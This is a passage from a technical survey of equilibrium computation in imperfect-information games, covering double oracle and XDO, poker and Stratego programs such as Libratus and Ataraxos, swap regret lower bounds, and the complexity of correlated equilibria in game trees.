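*Double oracle* starts with a few complete strategies per player and solves the small part of the payoff table that these strategies cover. It then finds each player's best response to the opponent's solution among all strategies of the full game, adds these responses as new rows and columns, and repeats. When neither response improves on the current solution, that solution is an equilibrium of the full game. *Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which Lanctot and coauthors introduced in 2017, replace the exact best response with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so they never need a full pass over the tree.

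The weakness of this approach is that it mixes whole strategies. Suppose Player 1 in 52-card Kuhn poker has collected three plans: always bet, always check and fold to a bet, and always check and call. Every mixture of the three treats all 52 cards alike. Player 1 cannot bet more often with high cards until he collects more plans, and each new plan fixes his choices for all 52 cards at once. Each of his 3⁵² plans is a corner of the strategy polytope, so no mixture of the other plans can replace it.

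In principle he does not need so many. Each of his strategies has 104 free numbers, and by Carathéodory's theorem, any point in a 104-dimensional polytope is a mixture of at most 105 corners. But double oracle has no way to identify those 105 in advance. Zhang and Sandholm proved in 2024 that it can take exponentially many steps on game trees if ties are broken unfavorably.

McAleer and coauthors proposed a solution in *XDO* (2021), short for extensive-form double oracle. XDO also collects best responses, but it builds a small tree instead of a small table. The tree contains every action that some collected plan uses, so the players can combine the plans differently at each decision point. The same three plans give Player 1 all of his actions in the small tree, so he can already play any of his 3⁵² plans. XDO solves the small tree with a method such as CFR.

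Each step of XDO must add at least one new action, because a best response that uses only old actions is already in the small tree and cannot improve on that tree's solution. The number of steps therefore grows at most linearly with the number of sequences. *XDO* also introduces a neural version and reports that it can find approximate equilibria in sequential games with high-dimensional continuous actions.

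An algorithm that takes few steps can still run for a long time. According to *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (2023), XDO halves its error target for the small tree at each stage, which quadruples the number of CFR rounds. After 20 halvings, a stage takes about a trillion times as many rounds as the first. If there are as many stages as information sets, the total running time is again exponential. The paper proposes a variant, PDO, that looks for new responses at fixed intervals instead. With an interval of 50 rounds, PDO had much lower exploitability than XDO on a sequential version of the resource-allocation game Blotto, even after XDO had visited more than a million information sets. The exponential running time therefore comes from XDO's schedule, not from mixing actions at each decision point.

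### Smaller games and poker programs

Poker researchers also made the game smaller, which they call *abstraction*. Merging equivalent hands still leaves no-limit hold'em far too large, so programs also merge similar hands, as Zinkevich and colleagues did for limit hold'em. Deciding which hands are similar is hard. Early programs compared hands by their chance of winning, which undervalued hands that rarely win but win large pots when they do. From 2009, many programs also discarded earlier observations to save space, giving up perfect recall and the guarantees that depend on it.

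Bets need abstraction too, and an opponent can always choose an amount that the small game leaves out. If it contains only the bets *A* and *B*, measured in units of the pot, and the opponent bets an amount *x* between them, the program can treat the bet as *A* with probability

$$\frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as *B* otherwise. When *A* is 1 and *B* is 3, for example, it treats a bet of twice the pot as a pot-sized bet one time in three. Ganzfried and Sandholm derived this formula from the equilibrium of a simplified poker game.

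The strongest programs then added search. They computed a rough strategy in advance with sampled CFR, and during play they computed a more detailed strategy for the part of the game they had reached. In poker tests that Farina cites, this reduced exploitability from 1,465 to 119 thousandths of a big blind per hand. In January 2017, the program Libratus used these techniques to beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, winning 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands.

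Since about 2018, researchers have increasingly used neural networks in place of abstraction. A network computes action probabilities from a description of the situation, so it doesn't need a stored entry for every decision point and can respond to situations that did not appear in training.

### Stratego

Libratus and its successors had to consider every hand the opponent might hold, which is feasible in hold'em because there are only 1,326. In the board game Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) puts the number of game states at 10⁵³⁵, compared with 10¹⁶⁴ for Texas hold'em.

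DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego by playing against itself (Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues, *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information*, 2022). It won 42 of 50 online games, but top humans remained stronger. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, the first program to surpass them. The paper appeared in *Nature* on September 30, 2026, according to *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (Zewe, 2026).

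Ataraxos also starts from random play and improves through games against itself. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. After each batch of games, training raises the probability of moves that did better than expected. Without safeguards, this kind of learning tends to cycle, as plain multiplicative weights does in matching pennies. Ataraxos counters this with one penalty for changing the policy too much at once and another that keeps play random. The second penalty and the size of the updates both start large and shrink during training. When the researchers weakened the second penalty too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then lost its capacity to learn and often became easy to exploit.

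A third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move in a real game, Ataraxos draws possible arrangements from this network and plays each candidate move forward for up to 40 moves, using 1,000 simulated continuations. The average results give every candidate *a* a value $v(a)$. Ataraxos then takes one step of mirror descent at the current position only. If $\pi(a)$ is the probability from the move network and $\rho(a)$ the probability under nearly uniform random play, the step gives

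$$x(a)\;\propto\;\Big(\pi(a)^{\lambda}\,\rho(a)^{\mu}\,e^{v(a)}\Big)^{1/(\lambda+\mu)},$$

with *λ* = 0.02 and *μ* = 0.002. If two moves are equally likely under both *π* and *ρ*, a lead of 0.05 in value makes one about ten times as likely as the other. The whole search takes 1.26 seconds per move on one GPU.

| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
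| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2 to 3 months | 16 GPUs for a week, plus 4 GPUs for 4 days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | under $8,000 |

One of DeepNash's developers gave the figures for its training time from memory. The two programs never played each other, because DeepMind said DeepNash's code no longer worked.

Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4 of its 20 Stratego games against Pim Niemeijer, who has won four world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. The games took place over three weeks, and Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it repeatedly. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against other players. The same design also beat leading players at Barrage, a Stratego variant with eight pieces per side, and set records in the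 cooperative card game Hanabi.

### Which guarantees are lost?

Sampled CFR still converges to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, although its bounds hold only with high probability. It also stores regrets for every decision point, which is impossible in Stratego. A neural network avoids this storage, but it uses the same parameters everywhere, so an update for one position also changes play at others. CFR's regret bounds don't cover this case because they assume each decision point has its own learner.

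When double oracle computes exact best responses, finding no improvement for either player proves that they have reached an equilibrium, so the algorithm can stop. This test no longer works when reinforcement learning supplies the responses, because a better response may exist that training did not find.

The most important loss is that nobody can calculate how exploitable the final strategy is, because that requires an exact best response. Cepheus, the limit hold'em program, has a proven bound on what any opponent can win from it in the long run, but Ataraxos has none. Its 15 wins in 20 games against an expert show that the expert found no reliable weakness in those games. If a trained opponent beat it, that would show a minimum amount that it can lose, but neither kind of test can rule out a stronger opponent.

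Moves that do well in self-play can do badly against other opponents, as one of Sokota and colleagues' experiments shows. They removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the move network, so the search chose moves almost entirely by their results in simulated games between copies of that network. The program's Elo rating, where higher means stronger, fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved without search. The search exploited quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

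## Why does the number of strategies still stand in the way of correlated equilibrium?

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the learning methods described so far lead to coarse correlated equilibrium, where players decide whether to ignore the mediator before they hear any advice. This is a weak requirement. Suppose a mediator for rock-paper-scissors picks one of the three moves at random and privately recommends it to both players, so every round ends in a tie. A player who ignores the mediator wins, loses and ties equally often, so nobody gains by opting out in advance. But a player who hears "rock" knows that the opponent has heard "rock" too, and can win by playing paper.

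In a *correlated equilibrium*, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, players cannot gain by disobeying even after they hear their own recommendation. Let a *swap rule* *φ* name a replacement *φ*(*a*) for every strategy *a* that the mediator might recommend. A joint distribution *μ* is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player *i* and every swap rule *φ*,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,[u_i(a)]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\,[u_i(\varphi(a_i),a_{-i})].$$

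Coarse correlated equilibrium tests only rules that replace every recommendation with the same strategy. The traffic light in the two-driver example passes the stronger test of correlated equilibrium. A driver who sees red knows the other driver has green, so going would cause a crash, and a driver who sees green would lose by stopping.

*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, 2026) defines correlated equilibrium in a game tree using a mediator who privately recommends a complete plan to each player before play begins. A player can therefore use advice about later decisions to make earlier ones. Suppose Driver 1 can first choose a detour that avoids the crossing and is worth 1/4. If she drives to the crossing and obeys the light, she earns 1/2 on average. But a mediator who recommends complete plans must tell her before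 she leaves home whether she will have to stop. If her plan is "drive to the crossing, then stop", she does better by taking the detour and earning 1/4 instead of 0, so the traffic light is no longer a correlated equilibrium in this longer game.

### Swap regret

*Swap regret* is how much more a learner would have earned by replacing each strategy it played according to the best fixed swap rule:

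$$\max_\varphi\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_a x_t(a)\,\big[u_t(\varphi(a))-u_t(a)\big].$$

Suppose two players both play rock, then paper, then scissors, and keep repeating this cycle. After every third round they have no regret, because any fixed move would also have broken even. But their swap regret grows by 1 in every round, since replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock would have turned every tie into a win. If all players have low swap regret, their average joint play is an approximate correlated equilibrium, by the same argument that connects ordinary regret to coarse correlated equilibrium.

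A player with *N* plans has $N^N$ swap rules. Multiplicative weights can handle *N* plans because its regret bound contains only log *N*. But for $N^N$ swap rules the logarithm is *N* log *N*, which is exponential in the size of the tree. In the four-round game with two actions and two signals, log *N* is 10.4 and *N* log *N* is about 341,000. For Player 1 in 52-card Kuhn poker, the two numbers are 57 and 4 × 10²⁶.

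We cannot avoid this by considering only rules that replace a single plan. A learner who plays all 32,768 plans of the four-round game equally often uses each plan in only one of every 32,768 games, so replacing one plan hardly changes the learner's earnings, however badly it plays. Its mistakes show up only when a rule replaces many plans at once.

The classic method for low swap regret, which Blum and Mansour published in 2007, runs a separate learner for each strategy. In every round, the learner for strategy *a* proposes a distribution $q_a$ to play in place of *a*. The main algorithm then chooses probabilities *x* that the proposals leave unchanged:

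$$x(b)=\sum_a x(a)\,q_a(b)\quad\text{for every strategy } b.$$

The algorithm passes the round's payoffs to each learner, scaled by *x*(*a*). The learner for *a* ensures that no single replacement for *a* would have done much better than its own proposals. Because the average of the proposals, weighted by *x*(*a*), is *x* itself, the *N* learners' regrets add up to exactly the swap regret.

If the learners use multiplicative weights and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the swap regret per round falls below *ε* after $N\log N/(2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. For *ε* = 0.01, that is 1.7 billion rounds of learning for the four-round game, compared with 52,000 for ordinary regret. The method also stores *N*² weights, or about a billion. The kernel method could shrink each learner to the size of the decision tree, but there would still be *N* learners.

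### Learners that run at different speeds

In 2023, Peng and Rubinstein, and also Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, found a method that needs far fewer learners. It combines *D* ordinary learners that work at different speeds. The fastest updates its strategy every round and restarts every *H* rounds. The next updates every *H* rounds and restarts every *H*² rounds, and so on, for a total of $H^D$ rounds. In each round, the player picks one of the *D* learners at random and uses its current strategy.

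Suppose one of the slower learners keeps the same strategy for a block of rounds. Whatever replacements a swap rule makes, they can earn no more in this block than the best fixed plan for the block. The next faster learner starts afresh at the beginning of the block, so by the end it has earned almost as much as that plan. A swap rule can therefore raise a learner's earnings only to about the level of the next faster one. Let $E_k$ be the average earnings of learner *k*, counting from the fastest, and let *δ* be the ordinary regret per update that each learner allows. The swap regret per round is then at most

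$$\frac1D\Big[(1-E_1)+(E_1+\delta-E_2)+\dots+(E_{D-1}+\delta-E_D)\Big]\;\le\;\frac1D+\delta .$$

Any of the linear-time methods for trees can serve as the ordinary learners. With multiplicative weights on the plans, *δ* is $\sqrt{\log N/(2H)}$, so *H* needs to grow only with log *N*. The method takes $H^D$ rounds, and *D* has to be larger than 1/*ε*. The number of rounds is therefore polynomial for any fixed accuracy but grows exponentially as *ε* shrinks. The table gives the guarantees for 52-card Kuhn poker, with payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

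| Swap regret per round | Rounds, one learner per plan | Rounds, learners at different speeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 × 10²⁶ | 10⁹ |
| 0.1 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 10⁶⁰ |

A billion rounds is feasible, but a possible gain of half the payoff range is hardly an equilibrium.

Dagan and colleagues also proved that little improvement is possible for games written as payoff tables. Unless a learner plays on the order of *N* rounds, an adversary can make it need a number of rounds exponential in a power of 1/*ε*.

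### An adversary for game trees

That result left the question open for trees. The adversary for tables rewards one option in each round and gives no reward for the others. On a tree, rewarding a plan also rewards every other plan that shares some of its sequences, which might have made learning easier.

Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, showed that it does not help enough. In their game, the player picks one of *k* groups, sees one of *n* signals, and then chooses between two actions. A plan consists of a group and an action for each signal, so there are $k\,2^n$ plans but only $2kn$ final actions. To reward a target plan, the adversary gives the player's plan 1 for each signal where it agrees with the target and −1 for each where it differs, averaged over the *n* signals. Plans from other groups get 0.

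The target earns 1, while a random plan from the same group earns close to 0 because it agrees with the target only about half the time. Although these payoffs are linear in the sequences, they distinguish the target almost perfectly from other randomly drawn plans. With 10,000 signals, the adversary could draw 10⁴⁰ random plans, and the chance that even one pair of them would earn more than 0.2 against each other is less than one in a million. The adversary can therefore use a small tree to imitate an enormous table.

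A plan that resembles several targets does little better than a plan that resembles one. The learner cannot prepare for future targets because they are random, and resembling past targets helps little because, within each group, the adversary uses the targets in a fixed order and never returns to an earlier one. At any time, only the last target that a plan resembles can still earn it anything substantial. Each plan is therefore worth about as much as playing one option of the table with some probability and a worthless option otherwise. Any learner on the tree then corresponds to a learner on the table with almost the same swap regret, which the adversary for tables keeps high.

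For a game tree with *m* nodes, Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that swap regret *ε* takes at least

$$\exp\!\Big(\Omega\big(\min\{m^{1/14},\,\varepsilon^{-1/6}\}\big)\Big)$$

rounds, where Ω hides a constant factor. No learner can therefore guarantee low swap regret in a number of rounds that is polynomial in both *m* and 1/*ε*. This holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and the adversary fixes all payoffs in advance. *Efficient Swap Regret Minimization in Combinatorial Bandits* (2026) points out that the bound also covers players who see only their own payoffs, since they have less information.

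The theorem describes how the number of rounds grows, but its bound is weak at practical sizes. For a tree with 10¹⁴ nodes, $m^{1/14}$ is 10, so the bound is at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 rounds, if we ignore the hidden constant.

The theorem also concerns payoffs that an adversary chooses. If all players use the same known algorithm, their payoffs may be much easier to predict, as they are with optimistic learning. The theorem therefore does not quite establish the claim by Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, that independent learning "inherently fails" to reach correlated equilibrium in polynomial time.

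### Can a program compute a correlated equilibrium without learning?

A correlated equilibrium of a payoff table is a solution of a linear program with one variable for each combination of strategies. For 52-card Kuhn poker, that means about 10⁵⁶ variables. In 2008, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found a polynomial-time algorithm for many games with a large number of players, but it requires each player to have only polynomially many strategies.

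Finding a correlated equilibrium is never harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for the class *PPAD*, which contains problems where a solution must exist because a path that starts somewhere also has to end somewhere, but the path may be exponentially long. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for PPAD-complete problems. Researchers have long regarded correlated equilibrium as easier to find than Nash equilibrium, and it is easier when the game is written as a payoff table.

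*Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) challenged this view for games with richer strategy sets. A continuous function *f* that maps a high-dimensional cube into itself can be used to define a two-player game. Player 1 picks a point *x* and wants it to be close to Player 2's point *y*, while Player 2 wants *y* to be close to *f*(*x*). At a Nash equilibrium, *x* = *y* = *f*(*x*), so *x* is a fixed point of *f*, and finding such a point is PPAD-complete.

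A mediator has more freedom. Each player's best reply to a recommendation is the average of what the other player might be aiming at or choosing, so the points recommended to Player 1 only have to form a *fixed set*, where every point is an average of values of *f* at points in the set. For example, if *f* rotates a square by 180 degrees about its center, two opposite corners form a fixed set, although neither is a fixed point.

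Rough fixed sets are easy to find. If we start anywhere and apply *f* about 1/*ε* times, the points along the way form a fixed set with an error of *ε*. Finding a fixed set is therefore only known to be PPAD-hard under two conditions: the number of points is at most polynomial, and the error must be small compared with one over that number.

The proof uses slower versions of *f*, which move each point *x* only a small fraction of the way toward *f*(*x*). Points in a fixed set of a slow version must be close together, and if a tight cluster stays in place on average, *f* must have an approximate fixed point nearby. The proof makes this argument precise by running versions with different speeds side by side in the same game.

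Anagnostides and colleagues then extended the result to games on general polytopes where payoffs are linear in each player's own strategy, as they are in the sequence form. They could prove hardness only for exponentially small errors. For errors that shrink polynomially with the size of the game, they needed a *PCP theorem for PPAD*, which states, roughly, that a certain PPAD-complete circuit problem stays hard even if a solution may violate a small fixed share of the conditions. If the theorem holds, finding a correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-hard at polynomially small errors too, as long as the output lists at most a given polynomial number of combinations. OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026, in a manuscript that the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists as *A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD*, but Anagnostides and colleagues are treating the theorem as an assumption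 until human experts verify the proof.

This does not settle the question for game trees. The hard polytopes use constraints such as $w_2\le2w_1$ and $w_2\le2(1-w_1)$, while the equations of the sequence form only divide a number among actions. The November 2026 version of the paper by Anagnostides and colleagues lists the complexity of computing a correlated equilibrium in an extensive-form game as an open problem.

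In the same month, Cheval and colleagues partly answered this question by proving that the problem belongs to PPAD for any number of players with perfect recall. With three or more players, a Nash equilibrium may require irrational numbers, so a program cannot simply output one. Their algorithm, which they derived with GPT-6.2 Astra, has four steps.

1. Find an approximate Nash equilibrium with an extremely small error, which is a PPAD problem.
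2. Rewrite each player's strategy as a mixture of at most $d_i+1$ plans, where $d_i$ is the number of free probabilities in a behavior strategy.
3. Select at most $1+\sum_i d_i(d_i+1)$ combinations of these plans, weighted so that every possible deviation gains exactly as much as before.
4. Solve a linear program for an exact correlated equilibrium on the selected combinations. The recursion for best responses replaces the exponentially many constraints for alternative plans.

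The last step always succeeds because, for a given list of combinations, the smallest achievable gain from deviating is either zero or above a threshold that depends only on the game. The gain in the approximate equilibrium is below that threshold, so the smallest achievable gain must be zero. In 52-card Kuhn poker, the third step would leave at most 21,841 combinations out of about 10⁵⁶.

Cheval and colleagues also proved hardness for two players, but only when the output is limited to roughly $(d_1+1)(d_2+1)$ combinations. In their construction, a public coin toss decides whether the players play a given payoff table or a guessing game with many labels, where Player 1 wants the labels to match and Player 2 wants them to differ. In any correlated equilibrium, each player's label must look completely random to the other, so the mediator needs at least as many combinations as there are pairs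 of labels. If the limit is only slightly higher, hardly any combinations remain to coordinate play in the payoff table, so the players' choices there are almost independent and form an approximate Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows whether the problem is hard without a limit on the output.

Finding the best correlated equilibrium in extensive-form games is known to be hard. In their earlier *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025), the same researchers proved that deciding whether some correlated equilibrium gives the players a total payoff above a threshold is PSPACE-hard. Florian Horn strengthened this to EXPTIME-hard in 2026, which proves, without relying on any unproved assumption, that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. By contrast, when a game is given as a payoff table, linear programming finds the best correlated equilibrium in polynomial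 time.

Exponentially many strategies do not always cause such problems. Anagnostides and colleagues showed in October 2026 that correlated equilibria are easy to compute in Markov games with a fixed number of players and a fixed length. The number of strategies grows exponentially in these games too, but every player can see the current state.

### Weaker equilibria that learners can reach

Researchers have also restricted the swap rules. In *extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, which von Stengel and Forges introduced in 2008, the mediator recommends an action only when the player reaches the decision point, and gives no further advice to a player who disobeys. Obeying the traffic light is then an equilibrium again, because Driver 1 has to decide about the detour before she sees the light, and she prefers an average payoff of 1/2 at the crossing to a guaranteed 1/4.

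A deviation now means that when the mediator recommends *a* at decision point *j*, the player ignores it and follows some other plan from *j* onward. The four-round game has 67,072 such rules, whose logarithm is 11.1, barely more than log *N*. A learning algorithm can therefore use one learner per sequence, 170 in this game, instead of one per plan. Each learner chooses the plan to follow from that point if the mediator recommends its action. As in Blum and Mansour's method, the player then uses a strategy that the learners' combined proposals leave unchanged. The proposals act linearly on the sequence form, so finding this strategy only requires solving linear equations. In 2008, Huang and von Stengel gave a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the equilibrium directly.

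*Linear-swap* rules allow more. A rule of this kind multiplies the sequence form of the recommended plan by a matrix, which must turn every strategy into another valid strategy. Driver 1's reply to a mediator who recommends complete plans is linear, since she keeps the plans that go and moves the weight of those that stop to the detour:

$$x'_{\text{detour}}=x_{\text{detour}}+x_{\text{stop}},\qquad x'_{\text{drive}}=x'_{\text{go}}=x_{\text{go}},\qquad x'_{\text{stop}}=0 .$$

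The traffic light is therefore an extensive-form correlated equilibrium but not a linear one.

Farina and Pipis showed in 2023 that the valid matrices for a tree form a polytope with a polynomial-size description. A learner can then treat the matrix itself as its strategy. In round *t* it chooses a matrix $A_t$ and plays a strategy $x_t$ with $A_tx_t=x_t$. The regret against any fixed matrix *A* is

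$$\sum_t\langle u_t,Ax_t\rangle-\sum_t\langle u_t,x_t\rangle=\sum_t\langle u_t,Ax_t\rangle-\sum_t\langle u_t,A_tx_t\rangle ,$$

which is the ordinary regret of a learner who chooses matrices. The payoffs are linear in the matrix, so the gradient methods for polytopes apply, and both the time per round and the number of rounds are polynomial.

Some swap rules are not linear. Suppose a player sees one of two signals and answers "left" or "right". Consider the rule "always go left if the recommended answers to the two signals agree, and always go right if they differ". An even mixture of the two plans with equal answers has the same sequence form as an even mixture of the two plans with different answers. A linear rule would have to turn both mixtures into the same strategy, but this rule turns the first into "always go left" and the second into "always go right".

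The rule becomes possible if we allow products of two entries of the sequence form, which makes it a polynomial of degree 2. In 2025, Zhang, Anagnostides and coauthors gave polynomial-time algorithms for rules of any fixed degree, both for learning and for computing an equilibrium. Finding a strategy that a nonlinear rule *φ* leaves unchanged is hard in general. But a player who randomizes needs only an *expected fixed point*, a mixture of strategies whose average stays nearly the same when *φ* is applied to each of them. To get one, the player can pick at random from the first *M* strategies in the sequence *x*, *φ*(*x*), *φ*(*φ*(*x*)), …, where *x* is any strategy. Applying *φ* to each of these strategies shifts the sequence by one place, so the average changes by only 1/*M* of the difference between the old first strategy and the new last one.

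The cost rises quickly with the degree. The table shows how the sets of rules compare in the four-round game.

| Equilibrium | What a deviating player can do | Size of the set of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse correlated | choose one replacement plan in advance | 32,768 rules |
| Extensive-form correlated | change the continuation after one recommendation | 67,072 rules |
| Linear correlated | apply a matrix to the recommended plan | matrices with up to 29,241 entries |
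| Degree 2 | also use products of two entries | matrices with about 5 million entries |
| Correlated | replace each plan separately | 32,768 to the power of 32,768 rules |

In this game, polynomials of degree 8 cover every swap rule, because a plan's eight last choices identify it. In larger trees, the required degree grows with the number of signal histories, so a fixed degree covers only some rules.

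### Sparse equilibria and a refuted hypothesis

After *T* rounds of learning, the average joint play is a mixture of *T* distributions, in each of which the players randomize independently. Researchers call an equilibrium *sparse* if it is a mixture of only a few such distributions. A coarse correlated equilibrium with only one is a Nash equilibrium, which is hard to find outside two-player zero-sum games. Foster, Golowich and Kakade proved in 2023 that finding an equilibrium with a few distributions can also be hard in Markov games. Two papers from 2024, one by Anagnostides, Kalavasis and coauthors and one by Peng and Rubinstein, extended this result to game trees.

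The argument uses a long game in which the players repeat a small, hard game many times. If the mixture has only *k* parts, a player who watches the others can work out after about log *k* repetitions which part the mediator drew. From then on, the others' choices are independent from that player's point of view, so the player can profitably deviate unless the part is close to a Nash equilibrium of the small game. A sparse equilibrium of the long game would therefore reveal a Nash equilibrium of the small one.

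Peng and Rubinstein's version implies that polynomial-time learners need at least $2^{(\log m)^{1-o(1)}}$ rounds to reach even a fixed accuracy in a tree with *m* nodes. This is almost polynomial in *m*, while a table with *m* options requires only on the order of log *m* rounds. The bound also applies when all players cooperate by running the same algorithm, unlike the lower bounds for hostile payoffs. It does not rule out learning coarse correlated equilibria in polynomial time.

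These results depend on unproved assumptions, so the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis could have affected them. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and coauthors assumed a related conjecture for PPAD, which states that finding the end of a path described by circuits of size *n* takes time $2^n$, up to powers of log *n* in the exponent. The new algorithms for 3-SAT apply here because we can write the search as a formula with a number of variables proportional to *n*. But OpenAI's algorithm saves less than a factor of log *n* in the exponent, which the conjecture allows. The algorithm therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, though a stricter version without that allowance would now be false. The savings also don't appear at practical sizes. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than $2^{131071}$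 variables and clauses.

Peng and Rubinstein's stronger bound is safer because they assumed only that some PPAD problems take more than *quasi-polynomial* time, meaning *n* to the power of a polynomial in log *n*. The new 3-SAT algorithm takes much longer than quasi-polynomial time, so it does not affect their assumption.
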